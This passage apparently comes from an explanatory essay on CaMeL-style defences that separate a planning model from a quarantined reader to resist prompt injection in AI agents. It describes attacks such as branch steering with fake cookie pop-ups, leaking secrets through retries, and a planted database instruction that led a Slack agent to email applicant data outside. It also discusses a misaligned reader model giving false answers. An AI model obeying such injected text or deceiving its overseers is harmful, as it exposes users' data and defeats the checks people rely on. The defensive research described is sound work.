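Because the plan is written in advance, people or software can inspect it before anything happens. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a form that a program can check along every possible path. For example, a security team might require approval before any step that disconnects a computer from the network. If some path skips the approval, the checker returns that path to the planner, which can repair the plan before the system calls any tools.

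*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that research has converged since 2024 on enforcing rules outside the model, as CaMeL does, instead of training the model to refuse. But the evidence for these defences comes from benchmarks, and Li and colleagues consider existing defences, including CaMeL, far from ready for real use.

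### False answers of the right type

If a plan contains branches, a false answer can still select the wrong one. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Many of their plans include a routine for closing cookie pop-ups, since so many websites show them. An attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like a cookie pop-up. The reader reports a pop-up and gives the position of its button. The interpreter then clicks the button, a step already in the plan, and the browser opens the attacker's site. The researchers tried checking the reader's answer against the web page's code, but this caught only some of the fakes. A second model also struggled to tell fake pop-ups from real ones without blocking legitimate work.

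Tasks can also fail because the reader can't request anything. Suppose the meeting notes don't contain Bob's address but mention that it is in last year's contact list. If the reader could send a message directing the planner to that list, anyone able to edit the notes could have it request the salary file instead. A safer reader can report only that the address is missing, so the planner has to guess where to look next.

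Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL lets a failed program run again, and that its tracking of values doesn't cover these retries. If a program fails or succeeds depending on a secret, repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time. CaMeL has no mathematical proof that rules out such leaks. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with security proofs checked in Lean. Their proofs don't rule out a leak through whether a single run finishes, but do cover the whole program, including any retries written in it. On the banking tasks, their agent completed about as many as CaMeL without its rules, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

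An answer can also turn into an instruction when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents and asked them to use Slack, a messaging service, to send Julie a summary of some job applicants. One agent read the applicant database, one sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside email address. The first agent and the coordinator kept to their plans, but the coordinator included the summary in its instruction to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole instruction as its user's request and added a step that emailed the data to the outside address.

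The proposed remedy is to send the instruction and the data separately, and to have the interpreter reject any instruction that contains text from a tool. In a larger test with five models, this reduced the success rate of attacks from 0.2% to zero. The engineer makes the same mistake as the coordinator when pasting one adviser's answer into a question for another.

### From a gullible reader to a dishonest one

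Willison's 2023 design already assumes that the quarantined model could "go rogue at any moment". The limits on that model's tools give the same protection whether an attacker has fooled it or it is misaligned and has aims of its own.

CaMeL's tags need to change to guard against a misaligned reader. In Willison's account, an answer is tagged as untrusted if it comes from untrusted text. A misaligned reader could therefore lie about a file that the user wrote, and its answer would still count as trusted. Nikolaou and colleagues avoid this by giving everything the reader returns the lowest level of trust, whatever it has read.

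Choosing the planner is harder. In Foerster and colleagues' experiment, three very different screen-reading models scored within 3.3 percentage points of each other, while the choice of planner mattered much more. CaMeL therefore works best with the most capable model as planner and a smaller one as reader. People who distrust their most capable model would have to make it the reader and use a smaller model as planner, and their agent would probably complete fewer tasks. If they made the distrusted model the planner anyway, it could write a harmful program, and only the rules could stop it.

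A weaker trusted model could write a program for the engineer to ask the capable adviser the same questions about each of the forty files. The adviser could not send an email, change the patch or add a question. But it could falsely answer that line 412 opens no network connection without breaking any rule. The interpreter would correctly label the answer as untrusted, and the engineer would still have to open the file to check it.
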